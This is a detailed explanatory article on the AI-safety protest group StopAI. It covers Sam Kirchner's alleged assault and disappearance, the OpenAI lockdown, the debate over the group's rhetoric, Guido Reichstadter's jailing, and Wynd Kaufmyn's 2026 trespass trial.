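Hall, who goes by Yakko, joined StopAI in June 2025 and moved into a house with its three core members, none of whom had a day job. "We get into arguments, we fight," he said in an October interview for KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026). He blamed stress and how little they agreed on besides the danger of superintelligence. On 28 October the group elected him leader. He wanted its message to be less frightening because, as Morgan quotes him, people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

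Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn say the trouble started at a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November, when Kirchner argued with the others about the wording for a coming demonstration, then walked out. Hall says Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head after he refused. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Hall later showed a reporter his discharge form, which supports his claim that he needed treatment but doesn't show who hit him.

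Hall says that on Monday Kirchner apologized but complained that the movement was going too slowly, and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". StopAI said in a public statement that the apology came on the day of the assault, and that Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Members say they then called San Francisco police to express concern, and that nothing came of the call.

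For the next few days the group dealt with the matter privately. It says it was in contact with Kirchner as late as Thursday evening and did not then consider him an immediate threat.

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of StopAI. KQED implies that he posted this after StopAI's statement of 22 November, but the technology magazine Wired had already mentioned the post on 21 November. StopAI says it expelled him, so he may have been announcing the group's decision rather than his own.

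### Friday 21 November

The defendants had planned a press conference on the courthouse steps for 8 a.m. The invitation, which Techdirt found later, listed Kirchner among the speakers. It quoted him as saying that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved and of everyone else on Earth. Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter spoke to the press that morning. Kirchner then missed the hearing, and Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest because he had failed to appear. The warrant was not a ruling on whether he had threatened anyone.

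Members went to Kirchner's home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. Hall told KALW that the phone and laptop were on the bed, while the bike and camping gear were gone. StopAI then contacted the police again, as well as security staff at the major American AI companies.

Goldman reports that OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. According to Wired, which Techdirt quotes, an internal alert described an activist who had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to get weapons. A senior member of the security team wrote on Slack that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the precautions would continue while the team assessed the situation. The company told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing clothes with the OpenAI logo.

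The lockdown was a sensible response even if the danger was probably small. OpenAI had a report of possible violence by a man who knew its entrances well from blocking them, and the people closest to him could not find him. The disruption from a lockdown was minor compared with the harm it might have prevented.

### What threat did he make?

None of these accounts quotes a threat from Kirchner directly. The most serious version comes from people who called police that Friday and said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco to "murder people". The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reported this in early December under a headline that presented the death threats as fact. KQED wrote more cautiously that authorities believed the threats had come from Kirchner.

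StopAI made a much weaker claim in its statement. The group said the victim of the assault was afraid Kirchner "might procure a weapon that he could use" against people working on superintelligence, but that it knew of no specific threat. Members were still saying they knew of none when Morgan wrote about the group in February 2026.

Members of StopAI had called 911 about Kirchner and had also contacted AI companies, so the police and OpenAI may both have been acting on the group's own fears rather than on threats that several people independently heard him make. Those fears perhaps sounded more definite each time someone repeated them. The callers may instead have been other people who knew something the group did not. The reports don't name the callers, so there is no good way to tell.

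City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market think tank the Manhattan Institute, reports instead that police responded to a 911 call about a man making threats near one of OpenAI's offices, and that it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner. This could be a garbled account of the same calls, or there could have been someone outside. No public evidence places Kirchner at an OpenAI office that day.

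The magazine also makes an important error in writing that, according to StopAI, Kirchner hit a member who "refused to let him purchase a weapon with organization funds". The group's statement says only that the member refused him access to money and came to fear that he might get a weapon. Hall has said he was worried about what Kirchner might spend the money on. Nobody in StopAI seems to have claimed that Kirchner asked for money to buy a weapon.

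Police warned that he could be armed and dangerous, according to the Standard. StopAI said that when it was last in touch with him, it did not believe he had a weapon or any way to get one. Police have good reason to be cautious after a report like this, so their warning is only weak evidence that he was armed.

### Why StopAI warned people about its own founder

StopAI published its statement on Saturday 22 November. The statement named Kirchner, which Wired's report had not done. The group said it had already told the police and the companies, and was going public to inform anyone else who might be affected. It disavowed Kirchner's actions but, according to KQED, also said it still cared about him.

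The decision must have been hard. Less than three weeks earlier, the subpoena of Altman had brought the group its most publicity yet, and its members were about to ask a jury to see them as peaceful people acting in an emergency. Now they were saying publicly that one of the defendants had hit a colleague and might be dangerous, and they were calling the security departments of companies they wanted to close.

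Keeping quiet could also have been far worse for StopAI. If Kirchner had attacked somebody and people then learned that the group had known of a risk, few would have listened to it again. StopAI had both practical and moral reasons to speak up, so the statement doesn't prove much about its motives. It does show that members would go to the police about a friend when they thought other people might get hurt.

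Publishing his name was harder to justify than calling the police. It could help a receptionist recognize him, but the companies could have given his name to their staff privately, and OpenAI had already told its employees whom it was worried about. The post also made a frightening suspicion about him public when he was not there to respond. But reporters would probably have identified him soon anyway, because he was a well-known founder who had just announced that he was leaving and then missed a court date.

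The public heard nothing until Saturday, six days after the alleged assault. By the members' own account, they called the police on Monday. Kirchner had apologized, they were still in touch with him, and they knew of no weapon or threat. On Friday he was missing, and they raised the alarm that day. I find it hard to see what more they should have done earlier, except perhaps press the police harder.

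In its messages that weekend, StopAI said it was "deeply committed to nonviolence" and wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence. It separately asked Kirchner to let the group know he was okay, and told him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from".

The group had often defended nonviolence on practical grounds. On its website, it says that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly if enough people cooperate. An activist who decides that peaceful protest is too slow needs another reason not to hurt people. Members gave one at StopAI's last public event of 2025, "A Vigil for Humanity" at San Francisco City Hall, where they held lanterns and prayed for every human life, including the lives of people at AI companies. "We think their lives are sacred and important too," one of them said, according to Morgan.

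### What friends and members said

People who knew Kirchner told reporters that he had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times and that they had believed him. They also described him as sometimes hotheaded and dogmatic. One fellow activist said she used to talk to him about toning it down, because StopAI would need support from many people. Kaufmyn said he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders," and several people said he often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister.

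These recollections don't establish why he left. They are sympathetic accounts from people who were looking for him, and friends asked to explain a disappearance afterward tend to remember the signs that seem to fit.

Other activists quickly condemned violence. PauseAI stressed that it had no affiliation with Kirchner or with StopAI. John Sherman, who had interviewed Kirchner on his podcast *For Humanity* the year before, publicly urged him not to do anything violent and warned that violence would "fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement".

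Sherman also deleted the interview, along with a documentary he had made with StopAI that had about 60,000 views. He may reasonably have wanted to stop spreading statements that now looked dangerous, but deleting the videos also made it harder to check what he and his guests had told their audience. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, had kept copies.

### The case against the rhetoric

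Weiss-Blatt had warned of trouble in December 2024, when she asked on Twitter whether StopAI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. She argues that telling people the world is about to end can lead vulnerable followers to turn violent, even if nobody tells them to.

StopAI's slogans included "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!", and the group described its blockades as an attempt to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". On Twitter, it called Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind the forum where Remmelt Ellen had defended the barricades, a "pro-extinction murderer". City Journal reports that at one protest, a person dressed as a robot with an OpenAI logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. Reichstadter had written about AGI developers and bullets in the month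 the blockades began.

The logic is also worrying. If everyone will be dead in one to three years, slow methods such as lobbying look useless. If AI developers are murderers, stopping them by force can look like defending other people. StopAI rejected the use of force, but it had spent more than a year asking the public to accept most of the argument for it. Its necessity defense had a similar structure, but the legal test has safeguards that a slogan on a banner lacks.

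It is unclear whether any of this explains Kirchner's behavior. The best evidence is Hall's report that Kirchner was fed up with the slow progress of nonviolence, but Hall also accuses him of assault. City Journal goes much too far when it calls Kirchner "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed", because it treats the most alarming version of an unconfirmed threat as settled and then draws a lesson about radicalization from it.

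Weiss-Blatt also brings up the Zizians, a small group with roots in the Bay Area's AI safety scene that the press has linked to several killings. The comparison gives her little support, because City Journal, which largely shares her view of StopAI, attributes those killings to petty grievances or psychosis and says they had no immediate connection to AI activism.

### The case for the group

StopAI's members say they refused Kirchner the money, called the police the day after the alleged assault, expelled him, checked on him when he missed court, and alerted the police and the companies once they found he was gone. City Journal gives them credit for this. It says that, of the conditions it thinks can produce an assassin, the one missing here was a circle of friends willing to ignore his behavior.

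People planning violence often tell someone close to them, so angry people are less dangerous in a group whose members will report a friend than they are without a group. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's coleaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing mattered all the more because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

Sizemore was speaking after someone tried to firebomb Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and StopAI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, including one in December 2025 that read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI said none of them explicitly called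 for violence.

StopAI said he had joined its online forum some months before the attack and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The group cited this as proof that its rules worked. The rules kept violent talk off the forum, but a ban doesn't change the mind of the person who asked. Members could call the police about Kirchner because they knew him and had seen him every day, but they had much less to report about a stranger who asked one odd question and left.

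Weiss-Blatt saw the attack as confirmation of the warning. She told Goldman that the signs "were there all along", including the November lockdown, and asked how long the people "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, disagreed about who was to blame. He said it was easy to conflate people who want to destroy technology violently with people who want regulation or a pause, and that it would be wrong to hold these groups responsible for violence merely because they exist. He preferred to engage with them, and said the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

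There is also some evidence that concerns other than extinction are making people angry enough about AI to hurt someone. *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a shooting at the home of a city councilor in Indianapolis, where someone also left a letter against data centers. The article cites Quinnipiac University polls in which 70% of American adults expected AI to eliminate jobs and more than half thought it would do more harm than good in daily life.

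### Dropping the dates

Both sides have a point, mostly about different things. StopAI's language was reckless for more than a year, but its members behaved responsibly in a difficult week. Weiss-Blatt is right that a group can forbid violence and still make it seem more reasonable. But the lockdown is weak evidence for this, because nobody has shown that Kirchner planned an attack, and one case couldn't show much about the effect of rhetoric anyway. Many people have heard that AI might kill everyone, including from news coverage of Geoffrey Hinton, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

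People who believe the danger is real also cannot be expected to keep quiet about it. Weiss-Blatt sees little to lose by dropping the warnings because she thinks they are misleading, but someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction would lose a great deal by staying quiet.

Ellen wrote "Find Sam" on X, and then asked people to stop with "the 'AGI may kill us all by 2027' shit please". This is good advice, because the short deadlines are among the least well supported of StopAI's claims and do the most to make patience look foolish. The group could drop the deadlines, and stop calling AI developers murderers, and still argue that nobody should build AGI.

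StopAI had started softening its message before the lockdown. Hall was elected more than three weeks earlier, and the argument at the planning meeting was partly about how gloomy the group should sound. Members had been living together under a lot of stress, and after Kirchner disappeared they spent some time regrouping. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Extinction Rebellion activists were mentoring them in what Extinction Rebellion calls "regenerative culture", meaning that members look after each other as well as the cause.

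### Still missing

Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the attack on Altman's home. In June, as Kaufmyn's trial opened, Gazetteer SF reported that no one in StopAI had seen him since he vanished. Asked about him at her press conference, Kaufmyn spoke to him through the livestream camera. "We're worried about you and we really care about you," she said, and asked him to get in touch.

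In July, Kahan wrote that the disappearance was still unexplained. The headline said activists were preparing for war, but nothing StopAI is known to have done since November supports that. Neither the June report nor the July one mentions any attack by Kirchner or any sign that police had found him.

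## December 2025: Guido Reichstadter jailed for returning to OpenAI

Guido Reichstadter, StopAI's other founder, went back to OpenAI's headquarters on Thursday 4 December 2025, although a judge had barred him from the premises. Police arrested him, and he spent at least that night in San Francisco County Jail. The arrest came less than two weeks after the lockdown over Sam Kirchner, and the day before Reichstadter's trial was due to start.

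He had announced on X the day before that he would keep protesting against OpenAI. According to KQED, the main source for the arrest, he wrote that the days left to end the race to superintelligence were "dwindling rapidly" and that nobody knew which would be the last. KQED does not say whether he mentioned the judge's order. It describes him only as protesting outside the building and mentions no chain or blocked door, so he may have been jailed for something that would have been legal for anyone else.

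### How long he was held

Jail records showed Reichstadter still in custody without bond on Friday 5 December. Nobody seems to have reported when he was freed. Goldman mentioned the booking again in April 2026 but not how it ended. Reichstadter was very probably out by late February, when Morgan described him as recruiting people for the cause, and certainly by June, when he spoke at Wynd Kaufmyn's press conference.

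Reichstadter's stay in jail was most likely short. The main bail clause in California's constitution lets judges refuse bail for some serious felonies, but not for misdemeanors. "Without bond" on the day after an arrest often means that no judge has looked at the case yet. Police generally have to bring a prisoner before a judge within 48 hours, not counting Sundays and holidays. If that deadline falls on a day when the courts are closed, it moves to the next court day. His deadline would have been Monday 8 December.

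The court's response to the alleged breach is also unreported. Prosecutors may have filed a new charge, or a judge may have warned Reichstadter and let him go. No court is known to have found that he broke the order.

### What a judge can order before trial

People charged with misdemeanors in California are normally entitled to release on their own recognizance, which means they promise to return to court but pay no bail. A judge can refuse only after finding that release would endanger the public or that the defendant probably wouldn't return. Defendants released this way agree to obey any reasonable conditions the judge sets. The state's supreme court ruled in 1995 that these conditions can be used to protect public safety as well as to ensure that defendants return to court.

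A stay-away order is a common condition that bars the defendant from a named place, or from coming within a set distance of it, until the case is over. A judge can also issue a criminal protective order, which is meant to stop a defendant from harming or intimidating victims and witnesses and can include the same kind of ban. The reports of Reichstadter's arrest do not say which kind of order he was under, when the judge made it, or what distance, if any, it set.

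A judge had an obvious reason to impose a stay-away order. Reichstadter was already facing charges over the 2024 blockades when he chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025, so a promise not to do it again would not have been very reassuring. But he was still presumed innocent of all of it, and a stay-away order restricts a defendant for months before a jury hears the evidence.

If a defendant breaks the order, the judge can withdraw the release, then set bail or stricter conditions. Prosecutors can also file a new misdemeanor charge under section 166 of the Penal Code, which covers willfully disobeying a written court order, including one made pending trial. The usual maximum is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, the same as for the trespass charge over the chained doors.

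The new charge could be easier to prove than the old ones. Prosecutors would have to show that a court had lawfully issued the order, that Reichstadter knew what it said, and that he broke it on purpose. They would not have to show that he interfered with OpenAI's business, which was difficult in the earlier case because the office was closed. A post on X announcing the protest in advance would help them prove that he went there deliberately.

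### The sidewalk outside

If the order barred Reichstadter only from OpenAI's premises, as KQED put it, standing on the public sidewalk might not have violated it. If the order required him to stay a certain distance away, the sidewalk was almost certainly off limits. The sidewalk police offered the protesters in February was only a few feet from their sit-in, so even a 50-foot limit would probably have covered it. Nobody has reported where he was standing when police arrested him.

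A ban that covers the sidewalk is a much more serious restriction on speech than one that covers a lobby, because the sidewalk is the obvious place to show OpenAI's employees a sign.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 1994, in a case about anti-abortion protesters who had blocked a Florida clinic. It held that such a court order must restrict no more speech than necessary to serve an important public interest. The justices upheld a 36-foot buffer zone around the clinic's entrance and driveway because the protesters had kept obstructing them, but struck down a rule against approaching patients uninvited within 300 feet of the clinic.

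That case concerned a civil injunction, so it is only a guide to what a judge may demand of a defendant awaiting trial. But it suggests that a small zone around OpenAI's doors would be reasonable for a man who had chained them shut, while a ban covering several blocks would be hard to defend. A judge could also have ordered him only not to block anything. That would be less restrictive, but police and protesters would argue over what counts as blocking, and a fixed distance such as 50 feet is easier to verify.

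Reichstadter's agreement to the order in return for his freedom, which prosecutors might cite, is a weak defense of it because most people will agree to a great deal to avoid waiting for trial in jail. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant's signature on release papers did not by itself make an otherwise unreasonable search condition valid. The same reasoning could apply to release conditions that restrict speech.

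Unusually, California also lets defendants disobey such an order and then argue at trial that it was unconstitutional. Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders had no such defense when they marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 in defiance of a court injunction. The US Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions four years later because they had not challenged the injunction in court before disobeying it.

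Reichstadter could have tried this, but he would have been guilty if the judge thought the order was valid. It would have been safer for his lawyer to ask the judge at his court hearing the next morning to let him use the sidewalk. He may already have asked and been refused, though nobody has reported that.

### Thirty days outside Anthropic

Reichstadter had a long record of protests that were hard on him. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. That year he also chained himself to a security fence in Washington over abortion rights. Morgan quotes him as saying "Civil resistance works" in a video from the bridge he occupied there, and as wanting radical change "in the shortest time necessary".

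On 1 September 2025 he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, and stopped eating. He took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). In a statement, he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" and to help repair the harm they had done.

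Reichstadter also demanded that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence, and call for an end to its development, according to Gazetteer SF. On the ninth day, Reichstadter told Futurism that if Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Anthropic had partly met one of his demands before the strike began. Morgan notes that in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's, had publicly ranked the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Reichstadter objected that they kept building AI despite this.

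Meeting him would have taken an hour of Amodei's time. But a company that grants meetings to people who go on hunger strike outside its office gives others a reason to do the same, and it isn't callous to refuse for that reason.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* thought the strike was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter argued that a hunger strike can work by forcing its target to give in or by attracting public attention. In the commenter's view, Anthropic was clearly not going to give in, and the strike was unlikely to attract public attention because it would mostly reach people who already worried about AI.

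The commenter was right about Anthropic but too pessimistic about how much attention the strike would get. Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered it. Within days Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and by the middle of the month three men were taking part. The strikes didn't change what either company did, but they publicized Reichstadter's cause about as well as the blockades had, without anyone being put on trial.

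It also gave others an example to follow. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He had a sign telling the company to stop doing a "really stupid idea", apparently a joke on the initials of recursive self-improvement. Pho sees a gap in the AI safety movement between how urgent its members say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Reichstadter is one of the few people without this gap, which makes him consistent but not necessarily right about the urgency.

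It is unclear whether the 2025 hunger strike was a StopAI action. Morgan says Reichstadter left the group in August, the month before the strike began. But Levy counts the strike among the group's protests, and *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed* lists him as still recommending StopAI's website to everyone.

### His reasons for going to jail

Outside the courthouse on 21 November, Reichstadter said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" because his children's lives and future were at stake, Levy reports. He compared humanity to people being pushed toward the edge of a cliff without knowing how close it was. On that view, obeying a stay-away order for months looks like a terrible mistake, because any day could be the last chance to stop.

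But this argument doesn't explain why he had to be at OpenAI that Thursday. The order reportedly covered only that company. If time really was running out, he would have used the following days better by going back to his chair outside Anthropic or holding a sign at City Hall than by sitting in a cell.

The best defense of what Reichstadter did is that an arrest attracts attention that another lawful protest would not. Going to jail for his beliefs also shows that he means them, which matters for a claim as strange as imminent extinction. This probably worked a little, since the arrest made the news. But his sincerity is not evidence about AI, and people have gone to jail just as willingly for causes that turned out to be wrong.

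The timing was also poor, since OpenAI's employees had recently hidden their badges because of fears about StopAI's other founder. Nothing suggests that Reichstadter meant to frighten anyone, but a security guard who saw him arrive could not have been sure of that.

### Three defendants become one

KQED gives no reason why the court moved the joint trial from 5 December to 29 January 2026. Reichstadter's arrest may have contributed, but it is very unlikely to have been the only reason, because the sheriff could have brought him to court from jail. Kirchner was missing with a warrant out for him, and the dispute over Sam Altman's subpoena was still unresolved, as far as was publicly known.

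No trial is known to have begun on 29 January either. On 23 February, Morgan wrote that Reichstadter was awaiting trial with one other StopAI member over the protest at OpenAI's headquarters a year earlier. That suggests his case was still pending, and perhaps that the court was already handling Kirchner's separately. When the trial opened in June, Kaufmyn was the only defendant. She said she had learned only the previous Thursday that she had to appear.

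Nobody has publicly explained why Reichstadter was not tried with her. California law requires people charged together to be tried together unless the judge orders otherwise, so something must have changed. There are a few plausible explanations:

- **Separate trials.** Reichstadter also faced charges over the 2024 blockades, and possibly one over his return in December. A judge might have thought it unfair to make Kaufmyn's jury hear about them.
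- **A plea.** He could have pleaded guilty or no contest, perhaps in return for a lighter sentence. This would be surprising, given how much he wanted a jury to hear about AI.
- **Diversion.** California judges can pause many misdemeanor cases for up to two years and dismiss them if the defendant meets certain conditions, even if prosecutors object. But a judge might hesitate to offer this to someone who had just been arrested for ignoring an order.
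- **Dismissal.** Prosecutors could have dropped the charges, though it would be odd to drop them against the man who put the chain on the door and then try a woman who sat in front of it.

Separate trials fit the known facts best, but no direct evidence supports any of these possibilities. Since Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco, no jury there had judged Reichstadter by June 2026. The San Francisco District Attorney named only Kaufmyn when announcing the verdict. The public record does not show whether the charges against Reichstadter, or any charge over his return to OpenAI, are still pending.

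## The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, June 2026

Wynd Kaufmyn's trial opened in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday 1 June 2026. By Tuesday 9 June the San Francisco District Attorney had announced that a jury had convicted her of all four misdemeanors. Judge Michael Begert presided over the case, number 25404422. Michael Foley prosecuted, and Rose Mishaan defended. Kaufmyn, 68, was the only defendant.

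An hour before Kaufmyn was due in court, StopAI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. One of the speakers was David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded Evitable, a nonprofit loosely affiliated with StopAI. Gazetteer SF reports that he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately and said AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads".

Mishaan planned to argue necessity. This was difficult because Kaufmyn had to convince a court that, on a Saturday in February 2025, AI was an immediate danger, like the gun to the head in Krueger's image.

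### The prosecution's evidence

Foley's case was that protesters had chained OpenAI's front door, and that Kaufmyn had sat in front of it and stayed after police told her she was on private property and could continue protesting from the sidewalk. The San Francisco District Attorney credits the investigating officers with making the case strong, so police were probably the main witnesses. Someone from OpenAI may also have testified, but the District Attorney's release doesn't name any witnesses.

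Kaufmyn hardly disputed any of this, so the effect on OpenAI's business was probably the hardest thing left to prove. ynet writes that police told the protesters to let employees into the building, which would make the obstruction obvious. But KQED reported that the offices were closed, and the District Attorney's summary doesn't mention employees, as it very likely would have if any had been waiting outside. The jury must have decided that chaining the door of a closed office was enough for the trespass charge.

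*Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, by the Lund University political scientist Holdo (2026), describes Kaufmyn's crime as refusing to get up and leave when police broke up the blockade. This is a fair summary of most of what she did, but it leaves out the intent that the trespass charge required.

None of the four charges required Foley to prove that the protest had put anybody in danger. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether it had, although District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety."

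### Whether Kaufmyn testified

It is unclear whether Kaufmyn testified, because neither Gazetteer SF's reports nor the District Attorney's release mentions it. She had a constitutional right to stay silent, and the jury could not hold it against her if she did.

Kaufmyn had good reasons to testify, because the necessity defense depended partly on what she believed and she wanted to use the trial to spread StopAI's message.

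According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Kaufmyn told a press conference in November 2025 that she became worried after going to presentations about AI, where she learned that "the existence of every human life on Earth" was at stake, sooner than people would think. A jury could easily have found this sincere. She also said she was not afraid to go to jail if it benefited humanity, which sounds more like someone who knows she is breaking the law than someone who thinks her actions are legal.

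If Kaufmyn had testified, Foley could have asked whether she heard the officers offer the sidewalk, why she turned it down, and what she expected the blockade to prevent. In August she said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that she had blocked the doors "to protest the race" to build AI that may kill everyone. The necessity defense requires an act meant to prevent the harm, not just to protest it, so the same answer in June would have helped the prosecution.

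### Stuart Russell for the defense

The defense's expert witness was Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who cowrote the standard university textbook on AI. He has warned for years about the dangers of building machines more capable than people. Gazetteer SF reports that he testified but not what he said.

The best guide to his testimony is what he told another jury about a month earlier, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he said that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would keep growing. If he repeated this at Kaufmyn's trial, it would have supported StopAI's claim that OpenAI and its competitors are in a race. A company that expects the winner to keep pulling ahead has a strong reason to hurry and neglect safety.

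Russell could also have helped Mishaan show that fear of AI is reasonable. Jurors who had never thought about extinction might have assumed that only cranks worry about it, and a textbook author was well placed to correct them. He was a better witness on this point than Sam Altman would have been, because he had no company to defend and was willing to come.

Russell could help much less with the rest of the defense. An expert on AI has no special knowledge of whether padlocking an office door makes extinction less likely. His own career could even have helped Foley argue that there were legal ways to warn people. In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that July he testified about the risks to a US Senate subcommittee. Mishaan could have replied that the companies did not pause and Congress did not stop them,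 but California's courts have said that lobbying can be an adequate legal alternative even when it fails.

### Did the judge let the jury consider necessity?

Hearing Russell was not enough for the jurors to acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. Begert also had to instruct them on the defense, and it is unclear whether he did. Neither the District Attorney's release nor Gazetteer SF's report on the outcome mentions necessity, although Gazetteer SF had explained the defense when the trial opened.

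Russell's appearance is the best evidence that Begert took the defense seriously. If Begert had ruled it out before the trial, he would normally have excluded an AI expert as irrelevant to a trespass case. Kaufmyn's surprise that Russell's testimony didn't win the jury over also suggests that he testified before the jurors, not just before the judge in a preliminary hearing. ynet's summary says the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they were asked to consider that question. But the article is based on other reports, and the summary's writer may have assumed that the jury rejected her reasons because it convicted her.

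The length of the trial is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would take ten days, assuming Begert would allow the defense. There were seven weekdays from the opening to the announcement of the verdict, counting both, and the lawyers also had to choose a jury. But that is still enough time for one expert and a few police officers to testify, and the ten days was only a defendant's guess.

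There is also no report that Altman testified, but Begert could have allowed the defense and still thought him unnecessary.

Precedent is a better reason to doubt that the jury received the instruction. Courts had rejected similar defenses in *Weller* in 1985 and in *Hsiung* only a month before the trial. StopAI had also promised that the jury would be the first in history to be asked about extinction from AI, so if Begert had given the instruction, the group had good reason to say so when it met the press after the trial. Gazetteer SF's report of that event contains no such announcement.

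It seems a little more likely that Begert admitted Russell's testimony and then withheld the instruction, but the evidence is thin. The court file should settle the question, because California judges have to mark each written instruction the lawyers requested as given or refused.

If Begert did give the instruction, StopAI lost despite getting most of what it wanted from the trial. All twelve jurors would have had to conclude that Kaufmyn had failed to prove at least one of the six requirements, though they would not have had to agree on which one. StopAI would then have little ground to complain that the court silenced it, and future defendants would know that even a San Francisco jury that heard from a leading expert had rejected the defense.

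If he withheld it, the trial resembled that of the Delta 5 in Washington State, where jurors heard expert testimony and then learned they couldn't use it. Kaufmyn's jurors could not lawfully have acted on Russell's testimony, even if they found it completely convincing. They could still have acquitted her in defiance of the instructions, since a judge can't overturn an acquittal. But California judges don't tell jurors about this power and may remove a juror who refuses to apply the law.

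A refusal would also have given Mishaan something to appeal. In California, misdemeanor appeals normally go to a panel of judges from the same superior court. Mishaan would very probably have lost because of the precedents, but the panel would have had to explain why Russell's evidence was not enough.

A third possibility is that Begert admitted Russell's testimony only as evidence of an honest mistake about the law, which *Hsiung* had made relevant to the trespass charge. That would have been an odd use of the testimony, because Russell could explain why someone might fear AI but not what Kaufmyn believed about California law. The guilty verdict on trespass would then mean that the jurors either didn't believe she had made an honest legal mistake or thought she had intended to interfere with OpenAI regardless.

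### Four verdicts, three convictions

Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported the verdict on 10 June and listed all four offenses, based on information from the District Attorney's Office.

On 22 June, less than two weeks after the verdict, Mishaan told reporters that Begert had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues". That left three convictions. Her remark seems to be the only public explanation, and it comes from the defense, so Begert's reasoning may have been more complicated.

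California judges can dismiss a charge "in furtherance of justice" even after a jury convicts, but they must state their reasons in court. Begert may have used this power or some other procedure.

He had a plausible reason to single out this charge. Section 602.1 is the only one of the four laws with an express exception for constitutionally protected activity. It also covers intimidation, which someone could in principle commit with words alone. The jurors did not have to state in their verdict whether they held Kaufmyn's protesting or her obstruction against her.

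In 1931 the US Supreme Court overturned a verdict like that, the California conviction of Yetta Stromberg, who had helped raise a red flag at a communist summer camp. The jury might have relied on a part of the law that violated her freedom of speech, and the verdict didn't show whether it had. Begert could have had the same concern about Kaufmyn's case, but this is only a guess at what "first amendment issues" means.

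The judge probably didn't think the whole sit-down was protected speech, since he let stand the trespass conviction, which concerned the same people at the same door. The dismissal is better read as a problem with one law than as approval of the blockade. Other judges don't have to follow it.

It may still have weakened another conviction. The unlawful assembly charge required that the protesters had gathered to commit some other crime. If the jurors took that crime to be business interference, a lawyer could argue on appeal that the assembly conviction should fall with it. Prosecutors would answer that the protesters had also gathered to trespass, and that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn of that too. This is a strong answer, but it would make the assembly conviction depend on the trespass conviction.

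Later reports disagree on the number of convictions because the District Attorney's release predates the dismissal. Gazetteer SF opened its 22 June article by reporting that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four charges, and mentioned the dismissal only further down. In August, *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) still listed all four offenses. Democracy Now! said she was serving time for charges including "interfering with a business", which Begert had reportedly dismissed. *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (Choiaqo, 2026) listed the correct three, but attributed them to the jury, which had convicted her of four.

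### The same expert in Musk's trial

Russell testified for two opponents of OpenAI within about five weeks. On 4 May he testified for Elon Musk in the federal courthouse in Oakland, and in June he testified in San Francisco for Kaufmyn, a retired community college teacher.

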